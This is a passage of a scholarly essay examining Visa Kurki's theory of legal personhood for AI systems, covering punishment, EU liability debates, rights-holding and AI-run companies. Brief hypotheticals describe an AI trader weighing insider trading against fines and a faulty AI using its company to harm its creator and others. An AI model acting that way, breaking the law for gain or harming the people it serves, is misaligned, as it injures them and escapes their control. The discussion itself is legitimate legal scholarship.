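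On the Orthodox View, the AI system would already be a legal person at this stage. It could decide whether to sue over a debt or waive it, so it would hold a right under the will theory. Its duties would also be distinct from the bank's because the subsidiary has limited liability. Kurki thinks this conclusion is wrong because the bank can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

Kurki agrees that the AI system is a legal person once the founder has withdrawn for good. He imagines a slave who gains complete and irrevocable control of a company in the same way. Her legal name would be something like "Mary Inc." and she could not marry, but he sees no reason to deny that she would be a legal person. The AI system's case is less straightforward because it lacks ultimate value, which raises the separate question of whether anyone can owe it a duty.

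The comparison with the peculium is persuasive about the AI system but awkward for companies. Kurki says that a one-person company is not a legal person either, only a further platform for its owner, while a company with many members can be one because it expresses a collective will that no single member can normally revoke. Lawyers call both kinds of company legal persons. Kurki can answer that they mean the platform, but he is then overriding one of lawyers' ordinary judgments after relying on such judgments to argue against the Orthodox View.

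### Punishing an AI system

Responsibility raises a more basic doubt about whether punishing a machine makes sense at all. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it does not. In his view, if an autonomous weapon kills civilians, there may be no human who can fairly take the blame, and the weapon cannot be responsible because nobody can punish it. Peter Asaro, whom Kurki discusses in the Finnish article, suggests that robots cannot be punished because they cannot suffer.

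Kurki accepts that suffering matters if the point of punishment is retribution, and he assumes that AI systems cannot suffer. But punishment can also deter. He imagines an AI system that trades shares for maximum profit, regardless of the law, and gets access to inside information. If the fine for insider trading is a multiple of the illegal gain, the system can calculate that the crime would be unprofitable. Kurki suggests that deterrence might even work better on AI systems than on people, since they may actually weigh the gains against the risk of getting caught.

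Unlike a fine, disabling an AI system does not require it to own property. Kurki points out that the threat of being disabled would not depend on self-interest or fear of death. A system pursuing a goal would recognise that it cannot achieve the goal once it is switched off, and would avoid conduct likely to lead to that. In his 2023 book, Kurki adds the sanctions of reprogramming and "forced labour", meaning that the authorities put the system to work for a specific purpose.

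Kurki gives several reasons not to rely on simply requiring programmers to build AI systems that always obey the law. Some programmers will refuse, and an AI system may be mistaken about what the law requires. Breaking a legal duty is also sometimes better for everyone. For example, a hotel might move a family to a cheaper room across the road so that a large party can have the whole building. This is a breach of contract if the family has not agreed, but an owner might well want an AI manager to do it. Programmers also cannot always predict what a learning system will do. If they deliberately build one to commit crimes, Kurki would hold them responsible as well.

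This is a good answer to the claim that punishing AI systems is unintelligible, provided that those systems take sanctions into account. It does less to close the gap that worried Sparrow, because deterring a machine does not make it blameworthy for the deaths. Kurki comes close to conceding this when he discusses John Danaher's "retribution gap". Danaher thinks that people need to see a wrongdoer punished and may look for human scapegoats if punishing a robot does not satisfy them. Kurki allows that the law might then have to punish a human too.

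Fines can also fail to deter an AI that owns too little to pay them. Suppose the AI trader with 2 million euros can make another million by insider trading, with a one-in-five chance of getting caught. To make the crime unprofitable on average, the fine must be more than five times the gain, or 5 million, but the trader would have only 3 million to lose. Even if a court took all of it, the crime would leave the trader with 2.4 million on average, which is more than it started with. Deterring the trader would therefore also require the threat of disabling it.

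Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant (2017) raise a related worry in *Of, for, and by the People*. They argue that people could use AI persons as shields against liability, and that victims would struggle to hold the AI persons themselves to account. The 8 million that the subsidiary's creditors lose is an example of what they fear. Kurki cites their article on a different point but does not answer this argument in either book. His grid does show that the shield comes from separateness. Making an AI system responsible need not release its owner, and a legislature could require anyone who sets up such a system to give it adequate capital or insurance. But if insurance alone would pay the victims, the case for also making the AI system a person is much weaker.

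### "Electronic persons" in the European Union

In a resolution on robotics, the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study several ways of handling damage caused by robots. These included compulsory insurance like that for cars, a compensation fund and, "in the long run", a special legal status under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. Parliament also noted that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human and not a robot.

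Kurki mentions the "electronic person" proposal as an example of the wide range of statuses between a tool and a fully separate person. He writes that the proposal could, at its furthest, mean separate legal personhood. It could equally mean an intermediate status in which a human can cancel the robot's decisions, which is dependency on his grid. He neither supports nor opposes the proposal. The two versions would give the robot's owner very different powers, so the phrase "electronic person" left much of the robot's legal status undefined.

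Three years later, the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) changed Parliament's position, stating that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Parliament reasoned that harm by an AI system nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with it. Where nobody can trace the harm to a particular human decision, the law can still hold liable those who create, maintain or control the risk. Parliament wanted operators of high-risk systems to be strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. It passed the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

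*Refusing to award legal personality to AI* (Papakonstantinou and de Hert, 2020) argues that the European Parliament was wrong to refuse AI legal personality. *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Mocanu, 2022) reports their view that personality would strengthen liability, because a victim could deal with the AI system directly instead of pursuing many firms along a global production chain. This would help victims only if the system had money. Mocanu notes that the EU institutions raised this difficulty, since whoever is liable needs assets, and giving AI systems assets means first settling their legal capacity.

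The Commission later proposed a directive on AI liability, but that failed too. According to the European Parliament's page tracking the bill, *AI liability directive*, one parliamentary committee thought the proposal premature and unnecessary, and the Commission officially withdrew it in October 2025.

### Smaller bundles

Some scholars have looked for a status between thing and person. The German scholar Jan-Erik Schirmer has suggested *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, which German law recognises. A company that its founders have not yet registered, for example, can have some legal capacities before it has all of them. Under Schirmer's proposal, AI systems would get only the capacities they need for their work as "sophisticated servants". Lawmakers would start with no capacities and justify each one they add, so they would not have to explain why an AI system that can make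 contracts has no constitutional rights. Mocanu notes that the idea dates from the 1930s and that a distorted version of it was used to strip Jews of their rights.

Mocanu argues that partial legal capacity makes sense for AI systems only if something like the Bundle Theory is true, in which case it could count as legal personhood with a smaller bundle of incidents. But Mocanu also finds the image of a bundle misleading. If no single incident turns a non-person into a person, any threshold looks arbitrary, so Mocanu prefers a gradient, where an entity's place depends on both the number and the kind of incidents it holds. This differs little from Kurki's theory, which also considers both, and a court would still have to decide what follows from an entity's place on the gradient.

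*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, also treats personhood as a bundle that societies can take apart. Joel Leibo and colleagues describe it as a flexible set of obligations, covering both rights and responsibilities, that societies confer to solve practical problems. For instance, they suggest giving people who contract with an AI system an identifiable party to sanction, without first settling whether the system is conscious. This is close to Kurki's treatment of the commercial context, but Kurki thinks there are limits to what can be a legal person, whatever a legislature declares.

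Daniel Gervais and John Nay (2026) favour attribution without personhood. Kurki's grid can accommodate this approach because two of its three rows concern attribution, that is, whom the law treats as having made a contract or caused an injury. A legislature can settle both questions without giving the AI system any assets. But if it attributes the harm to the system itself, the money for compensation has to come from another source.

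## Which entities can hold rights, and whether AI systems are among them

On Kurki's view, a valid statute declaring an AI system a legal person could still fail to make it one. The result depends on whether the system can hold the building blocks of legal personhood, which are claim-rights, duties and legal competences. An entity that can hold claim-rights can be a passive legal person, as an infant is. An active legal person must also have enough agency to bear duties or exercise competences. Kurki thinks that mainly sentient beings and organised groups can be legal persons, and that AI systems may be a third case.

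### Who can hold a claim-right

Under the interest theory, a right-holder must have interests, but too many things would qualify if that were the only requirement. Matthew Kramer, who supervised Kurki's doctorate, thinks that anything has interests if its condition can get better or worse, including rivers, paintings and elegant buildings. He also thinks a right-holder must have ultimate value, so he does not conclude that buildings have rights.

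That idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who distinguished three kinds of value. A computer has instrumental value because of what its owner can do with it. Art can have intrinsic value, which does not depend on its consequences, but it is still valuable *to* someone. Ultimate value belongs to those for whom other things are valuable. In Raz's example, a man's relationship with his dog may have intrinsic value, but Raz traces that value to the man's well-being alone. Kurki (2022), in *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, would trace it to the dog's well-being too, because he thinks that all and only sentient beings have ultimate value.

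Raz therefore denies that animals can hold rights, while Kramer and Kurki think they can. The two sides could agree about what dogs feel and about everything a cruelty statute forbids, and differ only on whether an owner who breaks it has wronged the dog. That disagreement is ethical, so the question of who can hold a legal right is partly ethical too.

Kurki makes sentience the test for holding claim-rights because he connects these rights with being wronged. A guardian who squanders an infant's money wrongs the infant, but in Kurki's view nobody can wrong a plant, because nothing matters to it. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor held that plants have a good of their own, since every organism works to keep itself alive. Kurki, following Sune Holm, objects that flames and hurricanes also maintain themselves. He prefers Christine Korsgaard's account, in which sunshine helps a plant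 function much as petrol helps a car, whereas an animal also experiences its own condition as good or bad.

The sentience criterion is hardest to defend when applied to human beings. People in permanent comas and infants born without most of the brain (anencephaly) are not sentient, yet lawyers count both as legal persons. Kurki calls such cases "exceedingly difficult" and concedes that these people may be unable to hold rights. This is awkward for him because he rejects a rival definition for excluding babies. He could instead say that sentience is enough for ultimate value but not required for it, but he would then need another reason to exclude plants and rivers.

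### Animals, rivers and idols

Sentient animals can hold claim-rights, so a legislature could make a chimpanzee a passive legal person even if the animal can never sign a contract or be held responsible for a crime.

According to Kurki, rivers have none of the three capacities. A river cannot be held responsible for a flood, because that would require asking whether it intended the damage or could have foreseen it. Nor can it exercise legal competences, such as making contracts. The legal scholar Richard Tur imagined a contract promising a river some goats if it rose. If a drought kept the water low, a court could not sensibly ask whether the river should have foreseen the drought. Finally, nobody can owe a river a duty, because it is not sentient.

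In 2017, New Zealand's parliament passed a statute creating a legal person called Te Awa Tupua, which it describes as "a spiritual and physical entity" that includes the Whanganui River. Kurki thinks the result is a legal platform with that name, which people administer much as they would a foundation or trust. If someone agrees to clear plastic from the river for a fee, the administrators have to pay. The Australian state of Victoria took what Kurki calls the indirect route, setting up a legal person to manage water for the environment without declaring any river a person.

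Kurki does not object to the New Zealand statute as policy, since calling the river a person can express respect for Māori beliefs. He also accepts that anyone who shares those beliefs has good reason to consider the river a potential legal person, because the beliefs imply that it probably has interests and perhaps agency. He treats Hindu idols the same way. Courts may speak of an idol's property, but he attributes the legal platform to whoever administers it.

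### Why companies pass

Kurki argues that the legal personhood of companies does not show that everything can be a legal person. Many people infer that it does, because companies are neither sentient nor visible. According to Kurki, they confuse a legal platform with whoever holds the rights in it. If "company" means the platform, asking which things could be a company makes as little sense as asking which things could be a debt. If it means the organised group of people behind the platform, the example shows that groups can be legal persons, but not that rivers can.

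He still has to explain how a group can hold claim-rights without having ultimate value of its own. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* uses an idea from the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela to explain this. Suppose Mary buys a service from a group of friends. They may share the payment, put it back into their project or give it to charity, and they often have not decided which. Mary therefore owes the money to the group and not to any one friend. The group's interests come from people who matter for their own sake, but those interests are not just the sum of the friends' separate interests.

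This account works well for friends who have committed themselves to a project and have a say in it. It is less convincing for a large listed company, where many shareholders hold their shares through a fund and do not know what the company makes. Kurki accepts that members do not "own" every collective project as the friends do. For projects without such members, he gives a different account based on whoever administers the project, and he also applies this account to AI systems.

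### Can a legislature make anything a legal person?

David Gunkel and Jordan Wales wrote in 2021 that an AI system can be a legal person because all it takes is for a head of state, legislature or court to decide that it is one. Kurki calls this the Anything-Goes View and says that Gunkel and Wales assert it without arguing for it, though he admits that it sounds like common sense. Siltala reaches a similar position using religious examples. In a passage that Kurki quotes, Siltala says that priests can speak for idols and holy books, which cannot speak for themselves, and sees no objection to appointing a legal spokesman for a sacred river or rock.

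Kurki starts with an extreme case, asking whether a parliament could make a legal person of the sip of coffee he took at 5.35pm on 26 June 2022, while writing his 2023 book. He finds it hard to understand what such a statute would mean. If he is right, there are some limits on what can be a legal person, and the dispute is about where they lie.

Supporters of the Anything-Goes View can appeal to legal positivism, the theory that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what a parliament has enacted, and not necessarily on morality. They can argue that because parliament makes the law, it can make anything a legal person. Kurki calls this confused, because parliament decides which rules are valid, but scholars must work out how best to explain them. Parliament could not settle the debate over whether ownership is a bundle of rights by passing a statute that says it is. Many prominent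 positivists, including Kramer, hold that only some entities can have rights.

Kurki uses an example from Hans Kelsen to show that the law can differ from a theorist's explanation of it. Under an article of the German Commercial Code, a buyer who fails to return goods in time is treated as having accepted them. Kelsen saw no need to believe that the buyer really accepted the goods, because the article is shorthand for applying the rules on acceptance to someone who did not accept them. Kurki adds a hypothetical case in which a corrupt elite sets up a legal person called the Great Spaghetti Monster, appoints itself the monster's representative and collects its tax breaks. A judge might have to reason as if the monster existed in order to apply the law, but a legal theorist would not have to conclude that it had become a legal person.

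The distinction between making law and explaining it does not beg the question, since a supporter of the Anything-Goes View can accept it. But it does not establish any particular limit either. Siltala could reply that the best explanation of "legal person" is "whatever the law treats as one". Kelsen's example does not rule this out, because people can accept goods in an ordinary sense that does not depend on the Commercial Code, whereas nobody is a *legal* person without law.

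The coffee sip example is also less absurd than it looks, given Kurki's idea of a legal platform. Parliament could appoint trustees, open a bank account and call the arrangement "The Sip". Kurki would presumably answer that the sip itself is irrelevant, because the trustees would have the same powers under any other name. A river's guardians, by contrast, have duties that concern its health, but a foundation can also have a duty to preserve an old manuscript, and nobody infers that the manuscript has rights. This answer is good, but it persuades only someone who already thinks that a right must serve a being that matters for its own sake. Kurki's limit on which entities can hold rights rests on the interest theory and ultimate value, and he grants in the 2022 article that his account of them may be wrong.

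Banaś (2021), in *Why cannot anything be a legal person?*, recasts the dispute in essentialist terms, asking what something must be like to belong to a kind, and reinterprets Kurki's theory using Khalidi's work on social kinds. Some social categories, such as public holidays, depend on official decisions, while others, such as recessions, have conditions that no parliament can waive. The Anything-Goes View treats legal personhood as a category of the first type. But only a day can be a public holiday, so even a status that officials grant at will can have limits on what can receive it. This is enough to support Kurki's minimal claim without appealing to ethics, but not his exclusion of rivers.

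Banaś (2025) argues in *Ontology of Legal Personhood* that "legal person" is an ambiguous term with more than one function. If so, a statute might make a river a legal person in one sense while leaving it unable to hold rights in Kurki's sense.

### Delivery robots with pedestrians' rights

The dispute already affects how to read a Virginia statute on robots. The statute gives a "personal delivery device", a small robot that carries shopping along the pavement, "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian" in the same circumstances. Gunkel takes this to mean that the legislature has given robots rights and responsibilities.

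Kurki reads the provision as he reads the German one, as a way of applying the traffic rules for pedestrians to robots without writing them all out again. He points out that the same part of the code gives electric bicycles the rights and duties of ordinary bicycles, and few people would say that a bicycle has duties. Kurki's reading is the more natural one for a traffic code. Even if Gunkel were right, the robots would have virtually none of the incidents of legal personhood. For example, a driver who ran one over would presumably have to compensate its owner. Kurki gives even less weight to Saudi Arabia's supposed grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia, which he regards as a marketing stunt unless someone produces evidence that it had legal effects.

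### AI systems that matter for their own sake

An AI system of ultimate value could hold claim-rights as straightforwardly as a dog can. Kurki does not say whether such a system will ever exist, but his view of ultimate value implies that it would have to be sentient.

*The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* describes a hypothetical society that comes to believe its humanoid household robots feel pain. The legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act forbidding certain gratuitous acts of cruelty to them. If the robots have ultimate value, the Act gives them rights. On the Orthodox View, it would also make them legal persons, although people could still buy, sell and scrap them. Kurki thinks they would be in much the same position as animals today. In his view, they would probably become legal persons only if nobody could own them and they had such wide-ranging protection that trying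 to shut one down counted as attempted homicide.

The example is effective against the Orthodox View, but it does not favour the Bundle Theory over every rival. Fasel, who defines a legal person as a holder of fundamental rights, could reach the same conclusion by arguing that the Act creates only thin rights.

Kurki's theory also implies, though he does not dwell on it, that whether the Act gives the robots rights depends on whether they matter for their own sake, not on whether the legislature believed they do. If the robots feel nothing, their owners still have every duty in the Act but owe none of those duties to the robots. Courts could therefore enforce the Act without anyone knowing whether it had given the robots any rights.

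Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon, in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), make a related distinction between fictional legal persons, such as companies, and non-fictional ones, such as human beings. The law may limit or withdraw the rights of fictional persons, but non-fictional persons have some rights that it may not, including freedom from slavery. Alexander and Simon tentatively favour non-fictional personhood for at least some advanced future systems, because they think it would keep the law more coherent, but they consider it adequate to treat the systems of 2025 as objects. They doubt that hybrids of these categories would work. Kurki's theory allows for hybrids more readily, because a legislature can grant the incidents of legal personhood separately. A robot under the Robot Welfare Act would be a hybrid, since people would own it as an object but it would have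 a few rights.

### AI systems as administrators

Kurki's other route to holding rights does not require the AI system to matter for its own sake. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* he returns to the foundation that preserves an old manuscript and supposes that none of its board members cares about it. As administrators, they still have an interest in nobody interfering with their work. This interest belongs to the role, so it passes to the next administrator along with the duties and powers.

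If a single AI system did all the foundation's work, Kurki thinks it could hold claim-rights in the same capacity, because people thought the manuscript worth preserving and set up the foundation for that purpose. If the rules require a newer system to take over every five years, the old system loses its rights when it leaves the role.

In Kurki's business example, a property tycoon owns land in the Blackacre District but is so unpopular that nobody there will deal with him. He founds a company, AI Inc., to promote the local economy, puts an AI system in charge and gives up all control, using Shawn Bayern's method for creating a company with no members. Elisabeth then owes AI Inc. 5,000 dollars under a contract. The tycoon may benefit if she pays, but so may every other landowner in the district. Kurki concludes that she owes the money to AI Inc. alone, because failing to pay would directly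 set back only the company's goals.

In 2016 three artists proposed terra0, a forest that would sell logging licences through automated contracts, save the proceeds and eventually buy itself. Kurki says that if anyone is acting here, it is the algorithm or its programmers, not the forest, which fits his treatment of rivers. On his theory, an algorithm in full control of a company running such a forest could therefore be a legal person, but the forest could not.

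These rights are thin, however. Elisabeth does not wrong the AI system by failing to pay, at least not in the way a guardian wrongs an infant by squandering its money. Kurki himself says that people owe such duties to the system only in its role as the representative of a platform. He explains how a human purpose can give an administrator something like a right, but his explanation applies only where there is such a purpose.

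### A company that serves no human purpose

*The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* then considers a case in which a programming error leads the AI system to use its company in ways that harm its creator and everyone else, and nobody ends the arrangement. The system has no ultimate value and no longer carries out any human project, so neither route to holding rights seems open to it. But Kurki says it still holds claim-rights and remains a legal person, as long as the legal system recognises its contracts.

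He gives two reasons. Lawyers can attribute an idol's legal platform to its administrator, but this company has no shareholders or board left, so the AI system is the only candidate for holding its platform. Contract law would also make little sense if some contractual duties were owed to nobody.

Neither reason is strong. If an idol's priests all died while its bank account remained open and a borrower still owed it money, the idol too would have no administrators, but Kurki would surely not conclude that the borrower now owed the money to a statue. He also makes the result depend on whether the legal system recognises the company's contracts, which is close to the deference to officials that he criticises in Gunkel.

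A better reason to treat the AI system differently is that, unlike an idol, it can act. It can make contracts, adjust its conduct to them and decide whether to sue. Kurki holds that an AI system without ultimate value can be a legal person by bearing duties and exercising competences, so he could defend his verdict on that basis alone.

The claim-right would still need an explanation. The will theory offers an easy one, because the system controls Elisabeth's duty. Kurki concedes that the will theory accounts better for active legal personhood, though he prefers the interest theory overall. He could accept a different theory for each kind of legal personhood, or he could say that the AI system can enforce the debt even though Elisabeth would wrong nobody by not paying. Contract law would then contain an unusual kind of duty, but courts would know how to apply it.

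Kurki adds that letting such an AI system keep the protections of legal personhood would probably be a moral mistake. That is a reason to close the company down, but its AI system remains a legal person until then.
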